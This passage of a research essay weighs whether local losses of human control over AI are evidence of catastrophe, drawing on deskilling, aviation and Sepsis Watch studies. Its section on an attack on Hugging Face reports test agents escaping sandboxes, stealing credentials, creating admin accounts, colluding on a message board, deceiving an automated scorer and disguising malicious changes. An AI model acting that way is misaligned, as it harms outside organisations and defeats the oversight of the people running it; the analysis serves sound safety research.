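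The agents also worked for one another. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the others learn how the scorer behaved. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents it recruited passed work on to others. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

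### Precursors and takeover

Precursor behaviour is anything AI systems would probably have to do on the way to a takeover but might also do for some smaller purpose. The July attack included a good deal of it, as agents escaped from isolation, used stolen credentials, gained administrator rights, divided up the work and tampered with records. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went on to alert one.

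The attack is strong evidence of unauthorised, coordinated action by AI agents against a real company, but it isn't evidence that they tried to gain lasting control over people. As far as anyone has found, their plans went no further than getting a pass mark. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the agents still running recorded the loss and waited. One agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering. Most of the deception that METR found was meant to fool the automated scorer, although agents also gave harmless-looking descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

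METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because this was outside the agreed scope. The agents' limited aims in July are therefore weak evidence about what the same model would do with a different task.

Access can also outlast the agents that obtained it, even if none of them planned it. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI's staff regained control, but first they had to find what the agents had left behind and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

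The research model also ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives to customers. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. These tests are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they give a reason to doubt that the attack represents what agents do in ordinary use. The attack is field evidence about how a laboratory tests its models, since a laboratory is also a workplace.

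### Why nobody stopped the tests

The technical reports explain quite well how the agents got out, but contain much less about why a company that had seen agents break into its server let the tests continue.

Some of the trouble lay in the test itself. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, in OpenAI's own runs. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

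(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents with unsolved tasks presumably also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board. But OpenAI had chosen to give agents very large budgets, and ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible.

The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They concluded that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

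Training had a longer-lasting effect. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some of that training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Agents that got results this way sometimes received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI discovered this later, when it reviewed the agents' reasoning. Until then, its monitoring of that reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research runs.

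OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, although an attack is easier to detect when the company knows what to look for. But staff did receive an alert on 27 June, linked it to the agents' message board and let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the server. They closed the route that the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. OpenAI had repaired the server without changing the tasks that gave agents a reason to attack it.

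An organisational researcher would want to ask the people on call that day in June whether they could stop a test on their own authority, how much that would have disrupted another team's work, and whether anyone had told them what colleagues saw on 26 May. They may also have thought the activity looked normal, since agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack things and an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. This last explanation is a guess, which could be tested with interviews and the messages staff sent that day, but not with server logs.

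METR's agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its training and its handling of the incident, so no outside investigator has reported on these topics. OpenAI says it is still reviewing them. It has promised to define which events staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause a run. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

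An episode on 20 September suggests that stopping a run is still harder than noticing a problem. An agent in training escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

Agents at companies other than OpenAI have also escaped from tests. METR says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A comparison of several companies could show who checks a test's connections to the outside world before it starts, whether that person can delay the test, and how long a mistake goes unnoticed, none of which could be learned by inspecting the models alone.

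### How often agents break out

Reports of single incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, because they leave out the runs in which nothing happened. A staged test can count both kinds of run. For example, if a tester runs an agent 120 times and it breaks out in 10 of the runs, the measured rate is about 8%. If the runs are independent, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. The rate would probably change with the tasks, the model and the safeguards, so it would be a poor guide to how often customers' agents break out. But a tester can repeat the same runs after changing one of these conditions, which nobody can do with the Hugging Face attack.

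Public reports also cover only some incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta's complaint also cites incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. If the figures are right, anyone who studied only the published incidents would have missed about two-thirds of the total, and the unpublished incidents may well differ from the published ones.

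The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The lawsuit might reveal more about what happened inside OpenAI. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. To decide that, a court would need to know what OpenAI's staff understood on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and it can order people to testify and hand over messages. A settlement could keep those records private, and lawyers will look for fault more than for an explanation. Even so, researchers may learn more about why the warnings failed from those records than from more of the agents' messages.

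## Whether local losses of control are evidence about catastrophe

People eventually shut OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face and took back OpenAI's own servers. In the other cases, people also reversed most of the losses or still could have, though some lasted for years. The third premise of the argument for field research is that such losses are early stages of a route to catastrophe. That may be true, but people also lose skills and trust faulty machines in societies that are nowhere near a catastrophe, so finding more examples may tell us little.

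### The links between a local loss and a catastrophe

A loss of control in one clinic or office can lead to a catastrophe only if it spreads to other sectors, the losses in those sectors make one another worse, attempts to correct them fail, and the result is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats each such step as a separate claim, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

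The cases show similar losses in medicine, government and software, but they don't show that losses in one field spread to another. Doctors who searched less carefully did not cause programmers to review less code. The closest the cases come to spread is shared dependence, as when one presidential order took Claude away from agencies that otherwise had little in common. Shared dependence can also make safeguards that look separate fail together. If ten agencies have fallback procedures that all run on one company's model, losing that model would disable all ten.

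There is even less evidence that losses of control reinforce one another. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests a link from deskilling to weaker oversight, but it did not test whether the engineers later missed errors. None of the cases shows the larger feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, the state and culture, though a study of one hospital or software company could hardly have detected them.

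Researchers have seen correction both fail and succeed. Robodebt continued for about five years after the first legal warning. On GitHub, human review of agents' code almost caught up with review of human-written code in less than a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes measuring separately how often people detect a danger while they can still respond effectively and how often they then intervene successfully. By that standard, OpenAI's staff detected the problem in time on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but failed to intervene.

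None of the cases shows a permanent loss.

### How much a local loss should change an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's estimate of the probability that a hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that a catastrophic process is under way, meaning one that will end in permanent disempowerment unless something stops it. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

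Suppose that someone puts the chance of such a process at 10% before seeing any evidence. She thinks local deskilling is 90% likely if the process is under way and 60% likely if it isn't, since people often lose skills to useful machines. After a study finds deskilling, her estimate should be:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%

A larger or better study of deskilling wouldn't raise this estimate, because the calculation already assumes the deskilling is real. The estimate rises so little because deskilling is also common in societies that are in no danger.

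Now suppose that she learns instead that institutions have failed to correct a loss. She thinks this is 60% likely if the process is under way and 10% likely if it isn't:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%

Deskilling is 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and failed correction is six times as likely. The two ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent given each hypothesis. This means that, once we know whether the process is under way, learning that people have lost skills doesn't change the probability that correction has failed. Under that assumption, the combined ratio is nine, which would raise the estimate from 10% to 50%.

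That assumption is wrong if the failure in question is a failure to repair deskilling, because an institution can't fail to repair a loss it never had. The second finding then already includes the first, and the estimate stays at 40%. Imagining 1,000 societies, 100 of them with the process under way, makes this easier to see:

| What researchers find | Societies with the process | Societies without it | Chance that the process is under way |
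|---|---|---|---|
| No deskilling | 10 | 360 | 3% |
| Deskilling that institutions repair | 30 | 450 | 6% |
| Deskilling that institutions fail to repair | 60 | 90 | 40% |

A researcher who stops after finding deskilling doesn't know which of the last two rows applies, so her estimate is 14%. If she also observes whether the institution repairs the loss, her estimate becomes 6% if it does and 40% if it doesn't. A repaired loss is therefore mildly reassuring, because 6% is below the original 10%. Researchers who want to learn about catastrophe should study whether institutions notice and repair losses, which few studies of deskilling have done.

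The same mistake is possible with several studies of deskilling. Five independent findings, each 1.5 times as likely under the hypothesis, would raise the estimate from 10% to 46%. But doctors, programmers and caseworkers may all lose skills for the same reason: they practise less when a machine does part of the work. After two or three such findings, another adds very little evidence.

The least certain number in the example is the 10% chance of failed correction in a society that is in no danger, because institutions often fail to correct things. If the true figure were 40%, failed correction would raise the estimate only to 14%, the same as deskilling. The failure is informative only if it is a kind that rarely happens in a society that is in no danger, such as when an institution knows about a serious loss, has the means to repair it, and still does nothing for years. The result also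 depends on the starting estimate. Someone who begins at 1% would end at just under 6%, even with the more favourable numbers.

### Tipping points

Repairs are less reassuring if societies have tipping points. In Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative catastrophe, the line for fragility zigzags upwards, because societies recover from some disruptions while becoming more fragile overall. At a critical threshold, a small disturbance causes a sudden and much larger change, just as a glass under increasing pressure looks sound to a researcher until it shatters.

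The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's account to criticise a simpler model, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, of how humanity might survive AI. Their model has four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might ban dangerous AI, AI's goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might be able to control AI reliably.

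In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh objects that limits on AI's abilities would not remove the danger if that danger comes from many modest systems in use everywhere. Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, institutions could still grow weaker as they adopted existing systems.

Her main example is a financial crisis, which can happen without one powerful bank manipulating the world economy. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system could absorb shocks until reserves had fallen too far. Cappelen and colleagues think people are more likely to ban dangerous AI after a serious accident than after careful reflection. But if the damage is gradual and hidden, there may be no such accident until it is too late.

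Vredenburgh also explains why careful decision-makers might not act sooner. Under a precautionary rule, they should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. A hospital that applies the rule to one polyp detector will buy the detector, because it helps patients and adds almost no risk to society. The rule might require caution if applied to all decisions to adopt AI together, but the hospital has no reason to apply it that way, and the rule doesn't specify which application is right.

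The banking example suggests that US agencies replaced Claude easily because alternatives were still available. Treasury engineers moved to other companies' coding tools, much as a bank borrows from its neighbour, which works only while the neighbour has money to lend. After the 2008 crisis, central banks adopted stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI, but says they need more work.

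The tipping-point argument is hard to test, however. If accidents are evidence of fragility, and a lack of accidents is also what one would expect before a tipping point, it is hard to see what would count against the hypothesis. Bank regulators can measure cash reserves, but nobody has identified an equivalent for a society's ability to govern AI. One possible test is to measure how long institutions take to recover. If they are becoming more fragile, they should take longer to repair similar losses, or need more outside help. Steady or shorter recovery times would be some evidence against growing fragility.

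### Objections to learning from present losses

If today's AI is too weak, even a well-documented failure to correct a local loss of control may provide little evidence about catastrophe. A doctor can ignore a recommendation on a screen, but hospital managers might find it much harder to overrule a system that ran the hospital better than they did.

The reply is that some of the evidence is about institutions rather than models. Robodebt's program was crude, yet officials let its errors stand for years. They would have had even less reason to investigate a program that was usually right. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that findings from current systems may not transfer to more capable ones, and allows that better AI could also improve safeguards. Anthropic's automatic check, for example, stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. Still, evidence about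 how an organisation treats bad news should remain useful for longer than a particular model's error rate.

Another objection is that these are ordinary harms. Governments wronged people on welfare long before they had computers, and professions have always lost skills. This is true of most of the harms in the cases, which is why deskilling has so little effect on the estimate in the Bayesian example. But an ordinary harm can still be informative if it also weakens people's ability to correct the next one. For example, a false debt that someone can't effectively dispute costs her money and also shows that a safeguard has failed.

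Kasirzadeh answers the related objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as a crisis that began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but poor evidence that it would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

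The objection that full disempowerment needs AI that can replace most human labour is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on institutions no longer needing people, which had not happened in any of the cases. If the Polish endoscopists had stopped work, their clinics would have had to cancel colonoscopies, even with AI. The cases therefore can't test the central step of the argument. Vredenburgh's point about modest systems is only a partial reply, because it supports Kasirzadeh's route to catastrophe, in which fragile institutions collapse, rather than the route in which a prosperous society no longer needs its people. Researchers could look for the missing step by studying whether employers can keep operating through strikes and resignations, since an employer that can do so has much less reason to listen to its staff.

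Finally, a takeover might happen before slow losses of control could add up to a catastrophe. This possibility makes the slow route less important, but it doesn't change what a local loss shows about that route. Weak oversight contributes to both dangers, as it did to the attack on Hugging Face, so a study of why people ignore alerts could be useful whichever came first.

### Adaptation and airline pilots

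Many people expect societies to adapt to AI. The best-known case for this is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adjust. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that aviation, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. But it argues that this history shows only that institutions can improve, and that they might improve every year and still fall further behind AI.

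Airline pilots are a good test of adaptation because they have worked with automation for decades. Even before that, in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer studied how pilots forget by training them, stopping them from flying for four months and then testing them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. US rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but after six months they are no longer allowed to fly by instruments.

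In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied 16 airline pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different systems switched on or off. Their aircraft handling skills were mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the automation off. Their navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error.

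The pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments. When the researchers made an altimeter lag, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off.

Attention seems to have been a factor here, as it may have been with the Polish endoscopists. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer was flying. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show directly that any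 of them had got worse.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a larger test, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. These results are less encouraging about handling skills than Casner and colleagues' result, but that may be because the studies measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, while the larger study used average deviations, which include small ones. Long-haul pilots also make fewer flights a month, so automation is probably not the only reason they lack practice.

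The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded slowly. Drawing on recommendations from a group dating from 2018, it invited public comments in February 2022 on a draft *Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022). Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reported that the draft cited persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation and suggested more opportunities for manual flying. The United States also presented the draft to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, in ICAO's *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*. The FAA published the final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), that November. It offers airlines and training centres guidance and recommended practices rather than binding rules.

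A regulator acted on the wider problem eight years after Casner and colleagues measured the weakness. That is slow by the standards of AI, where companies replace their models within months. The regulator's guidance also doesn't prove that pilots recovered the skill. In the study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better with the simulated failures than those who hadn't, perhaps because training covers only a few familiar faults. To show that the correction worked, researchers would need to test pilots again after airlines had changed their training.

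Aviation also has advantages that most workplaces using AI lack. Airlines have realistic simulators, and pilots must have recent practice to keep flying. Perhaps more importantly, the FAA could write its guidance without relying on an autopilot, whereas METR and Anthropic have both relied on an AI model to help investigate itself. If the people responsible for correcting a system depend on it, they may miss its faults for the same reason everyone else does.

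### When a loss becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't count dependence, or even a long period without control, as permanent disempowerment if people could still realistically regain their influence. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years might recover after 60. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why people will remain unable to reverse it.

This kind of loss also needs its own place in any estimate of risk. The paper divides the chance of an existential outcome into two parts:

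P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a disaster on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse in Kasirzadeh's thought experiment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of such a disaster is 5% and that one in five would lead to an existential outcome. Disasters then contribute 1% to existential risk. If there is also a 3% chance that people lose their influence for good without any disaster, the total is 4%, and someone who considered only disasters would miss three-quarters of it.

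Field researchers can find out what it would take to reverse a loss of control and whether people still have the means to do it, though they can't observe whether the loss is permanent. To restore unaided colonoscopy, a hospital needs doctors who learned without AI and have time to teach. A software company that has stopped reviewing its code needs people who can still work out what the code does. Losing these people makes recovery slower and more expensive, but rarely impossible. If every doctor who had learned without AI retired, their successors could learn the skill from textbooks and recordings, though they would make more mistakes.

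A loss of skill is therefore unlikely to be permanent by itself. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it becomes permanent because people no longer have the power to insist on a repair. Researchers can look for this loss of power now by asking who forced each correction and what gave them the power to do so. Robodebt's income averaging ended because officials still had to take lawyers seriously. At He and colleagues' software company, reviewers could not lower the output target on their own, and executives have little reason to lower it as long as output keeps rising.

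Researchers who count repairs should also count unrepaired losses. Suppose that institutions suffer 100 losses in a year and repair 80. The next year they prevent 50 of the easier ones, suffer the other 50 and repair 30. The number of unrepaired losses is still 20, but the repair rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, which looks like a decline in the ability to correct mistakes.

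## What the cases share and which research methods did best

The six cases compare as follows:

| Case | Process observed | Measure | Comparison | Direction of the result | Reversible? | Who held the data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp detection | Deskilling | Share of patients in whom doctors found growths without AI | Same doctors before and after AI, or rooms with and without it | A fall in Poland, no clear loss in Japan or Norway | Probably, with practice or more attention | Clinics and a national registry | Analysis of clinical records |
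| Child-protection scores and welfare debts | Delegation | Response to wrong scores; false debts | Displayed and recalculated scores; the department's older procedure | Call workers resisted many errors, Australian officials let theirs stand | Yes, but after about four years for the debts | A US county and the Australian government | Analysis of official records; public inquiry |
| Withdrawn AI services | Institutional dependence | Programmers' output; diaries; time taken to replace a model | Countries without a block; none for US agencies | Small or brief losses, with a slow replacement at the Pentagon | Mostly, by switching to other AI | GitHub, study participants and US agencies | Natural experiment; diary study; journalism |
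| Coding agents | Weakened oversight | Interruptions, refusals and code reviews | New and experienced users; before and after an output target | Less review at one company, more on GitHub | Yes, but unreviewed code accumulates | Anthropic, a software company and GitHub | Log analysis; experiment |
| Personal decisions | Delegation | Model ratings of chats; users' own accounts | Earlier chats; none for the interviews | Few severe cases, perhaps rising; users felt more in control | Unknown | Anthropic and the interviewers | Log analysis; ethnography |
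| Attack on Hugging Face | Unauthorised action by AI agents | Messages, actions and written reasoning | None | Agents broke in after staff had seen warnings | Yes, people regained control | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Forensic investigation |

Most of these findings lack a good comparison group. To learn what AI changed, a researcher needs to compare its users with similar people who did without it over the same months. The Polish study had no clinic without AI, and the order to stop using Claude covered every federal agency. Kreitmeir and Raschky could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere, but they didn't know which programmers had been using ChatGPT.

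The firmest findings come from studies with known right answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate what each child-protection score should have been, and Anthropic knew which command was dangerous because its contractor had planted it. Without such answers, researchers have only a rate, such as how often polyps are found or code is approved, and it can change either because people behave differently or because the work itself is different. An employer could partly avoid this weakness by mixing a few cases with known answers into ordinary work and repeating the exercise every year.

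Results also differ within a single case. Some of the disagreement comes from measurement, since the Polish and Norwegian doctors counted different growths, and a silent approval counts as a review in one study of code but not in another. Some of it may be real, because whether people lose control could depend on local conditions such as output targets or who has to prove an error. There may also be no general trend, and six cases are too few to tell.

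In nearly every case, the organisation that used or sold the AI also held the data, which limits what outsiders can discover even if the organisation is honest. Stapleton and colleagues learned that one column of their data was unreliable only when county staff told them. METR could trace few of the agents' messages until OpenAI shared nearly all the relevant transcripts.

The losses began in different ways, which affects how one should study them. Robodebt and the software company's output target each started with a decision, so a public inquiry can find out who made it, what they knew and when they could have stopped. Nobody decided that endoscopists should look less carefully or that people should ask a chatbot about their marriages, so an inquiry would be nearly useless in those cases. If those losses are real, they have no date and no responsible official, and only repeated measurement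 will reveal them.

### Comparative advantage

The fourth premise is that field research has a comparative advantage in studying slow risks rather than sudden takeover. Economists use comparative advantage to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, and the same reasoning applies to research teams.

Suppose a team can spend a year on either risk and produces these amounts of useful evidence. The numbers are invented, and there is no unit for measuring useful evidence.

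| Team | Evidence on gradual risk | Evidence on takeover | Takeover evidence given up per unit on gradual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field research | 4 | 1 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Laboratory evaluation | 6 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |

Laboratory teams, which test models or people under controlled conditions, are better than field teams at studying both takeover and gradual risk. For each unit of evidence it produces on gradual risk, a laboratory team gives up one unit of evidence on takeover, while a field team gives up only a quarter of a unit. Field research therefore has the comparative advantage in gradual risk.

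Take 12 teams of each kind. If every team splits its year equally between the two risks, the total is:

Gradual risk: (12 × 2) + (12 × 3) = 60

Takeover: (12 × 0.5) + (12 × 3) = 42

If all 12 field teams work on gradual risk instead, they produce 48 units of evidence. Two laboratory teams can add the 12 units needed to match the previous total of 60, and the other ten laboratory teams produce 60 units on takeover. That is 18 more units on takeover than before, with no additional researchers.

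This is a good argument about how to use existing field researchers, but it is little help in deciding whether to fund more of them. If the money for the 12 field teams could pay for 12 more laboratory teams, ten of the resulting 24 laboratory teams could produce the same 60 units on gradual risk, and the other 14 would produce 84 on takeover. With these yields, a funder should pay for field research on gradual risk only if a field team costs less than two-thirds as much as a laboratory team or can learn things that a laboratory can't.

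Comparative advantage is also very easy to have, because it exists whenever the two ratios differ. If the field team's yields were 100 times smaller, at 0.04 and 0.01, the team would still give up only a quarter of a unit for each unit it gained. Its comparative advantage would be the same, but it would produce hardly enough to justify its expenses. So the fourth premise could be true without giving anyone a reason to pay for the work.

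The cases give some idea of how realistic the invented yields are. One unit on takeover is probably too low for field research. The main unanswered questions about the attack on Hugging Face are why staff let the tests continue and who could have stopped them, and interviews would help answer both. But field research would have to produce more than four units on takeover to reverse the advantage if the laboratory yields stayed the same.

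Six units on takeover may be too high a figure for laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence for policymakers, warns that tests before release often fail to predict how models behave in real use. Models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and may behave differently during one. Even so, the advantage would reverse only if laboratories produced fewer than 1.5 units on takeover.

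The laboratories' six units on gradual risk look the most doubtful. A laboratory can measure how often people approve a dangerous command, but it can't recreate a government department that ignores legal advice for five years. If laboratories produce fewer than four units, field research is the better method for studying gradual risk and doesn't need an argument from comparative advantage. This seems likely for evidence on whether institutions repair their losses, which changes an estimate of the probability of catastrophe more than another example of deskilling would. The premise is therefore probably right about the direction of the advantage, but the size is unknown.

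### Who produced the evidence

Several professions did the field research in these cases, and their contributions were unequal. Gastroenterologists ran the colonoscopy studies, mostly using records that clinics and Norway's registry would have kept anyway. Statistical analysis of a county's files showed how call workers handled wrong scores. Economists studied the Italian block, and Anthropic analysed its own logs. Lawyers and official investigators established most of what the public knows about Robodebt.

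All of this evidence comes from the field, but much of it isn't sociotechnical research in Chen and Metcalf's narrower sense. Only one of the main studies, by Beacock and colleagues, used ethnography, in which researchers spend time with people in their own surroundings. Judging by these studies, someone who wants to know whether doctors are losing skills would learn more from a registry and a good trial than from ethnography in a clinic.

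That record depends partly on which researchers have tried. Beacock and colleagues believed their study was the first in-depth ethnography of how people fit chatbots into their lives. Looking for measurable losses also favours methods that produce numbers. An ethnographer is more likely to discover what a hospital or an office should have been measuring, and the best example predates today's chatbots.

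### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but its first symptoms are easy to mistake for something else. In November 2018, Duke University's health system introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The software scores each patient's risk every hour and flags patients at medium or high risk in an iPad app.

The emergency physicians had no time to watch another app, so Duke gave the job to its rapid response nurses, who monitor patients' condition. When the app flagged a patient as high risk, a nurse phoned the physician, who decided whether to start treatment.

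Under this arrangement, according to *Repairing Innovation*, a study for Data & Society (Elish and Watkins, 2020), nurses had to call physicians they often didn't know and suggest a diagnosis, which nurses don't normally do. Royer (2020), in a summary of the study, adds that the nurses hadn't seen the patients and that the software could signal that a patient was at risk but not why. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls doctors asking her for a reason: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

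The nurses found ways around this. Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (2020) reports that they decided to make one call a day about several high-risk patients, when the physician was least busy. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they used their knowledge of the team's schedules, asked physicians how they were to judge their mood, and drew on their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new tool had broken established ways of working that someone then had to mend. They found that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

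The app tracked a patient's risk and treatment, so its records could show that treatment followed an alert. A researcher with only those records would probably have missed that the physician listened because a nurse had waited for a quiet moment.

This matters for any claim about what the software achieved. Managers at Duke reported a dramatic improvement in sepsis care, though in 2020 their evidence was still anecdotal and the results of a clinical trial were a year away. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the alerts at all. Regular calls from nurses may have kept sepsis on physicians' minds. Researchers could test this by hiding the app's scores from nurses on randomly chosen days and having them make their usual calls anyway, but someone first had to notice that the calls might be a cause.

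The finding also shows a kind of dependence that usage logs would not record. If a hospital believes the software does the work, it may cut the nurses' hours or copy the app to a site without such nurses. The software would give the same alerts, but patients could get worse care. Elish told Hao that a tool developed in one place can't just be rolled out somewhere else. *Organising new technologies* describes two hospitals that used the same algorithm to detect acute kidney injury. One sent the results straight to the wards, and the other sent them to specialist nurses who could spot diagnostic errors. An evaluation of the algorithm alone would produce the same result for both hospitals.

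The Sepsis Watch study is limited because it covers one tool in one hospital and follows the tool's introduction rather than a slow loss of skill or control. Elish was also close to the project, having co-written *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with the tool's developers. That closeness probably helped her see so much, but it might also have made her more sympathetic to the tool.

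The repair work could be good or bad for oversight. According to MIT Better World's *At MIT Sloan, Examining How AI Is and Isn't Improving Health Care*, separate research by Kellogg on the same project found that physicians resisted the tool because they felt it overrode them, and that nurses responded by protecting the physicians' autonomy. On that account, the nurses kept a human decision in place. But physicians' irritation with an algorithm whose alerts can't be explained is also a form of scrutiny, and the nurses' tact may have reduced it. To find out, researchers would have to record how often physicians disagreed with the alerts over the following years, and how often the physicians were right.

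Ethnographers could study a similar problem in offices. *Who's in Charge?* suggests one way distorted judgement in individuals could spread to institutions. Long before AI agents replace workers outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If what these teams produce fits their members' values poorly, more and more of the economy's work could drift from what people want, even while people still do it. A researcher who sat with such a team for some months could compare what its members said they wanted with what they approved. Chat logs and interviews with individual users would not reveal this drift.

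### The dispute over sociotechnical safety research

Some researchers claim much more for this kind of work than a comparative advantage. In the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate and that "only a sociotechnical approach" can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Nelson had led the White House's science policy office, and the article appeared as the British government was setting research priorities and preparing a summit on AI safety.

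Weidinger and colleagues made a more practical proposal the same year, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They suggested evaluating AI at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and its institutions. They found that most existing evaluations covered only the first level.

Lazar and Nelson's "only" is hard to defend. Robodebt supports them, since officials would not have learned to respect the law from any test of the software. But the automatic check that outperformed people at catching Anthropic's planted commands is an ordinary technical safeguard. Lazar's own position is less exclusive than the sentence suggests. After a workshop he helped organise at Stanford in November 2023, he said the best hope was to integrate deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power, according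 to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the workshop.

Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the event as a conversation between AI safety researchers and researchers who study fairness, accountability and transparency. The two groups have often disagreed about priorities, but *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap in what they want from AI and proposes research that both could support. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods.

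Researchers can prioritize AI takeover, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* does, without denying that people are losing skills or trusting faulty systems. They can argue that a long study of hospital staff would finish too late and that its recommendations would not stop a hostile system. The best reply is that weak oversight contributes to both takeover and these gradual harms.

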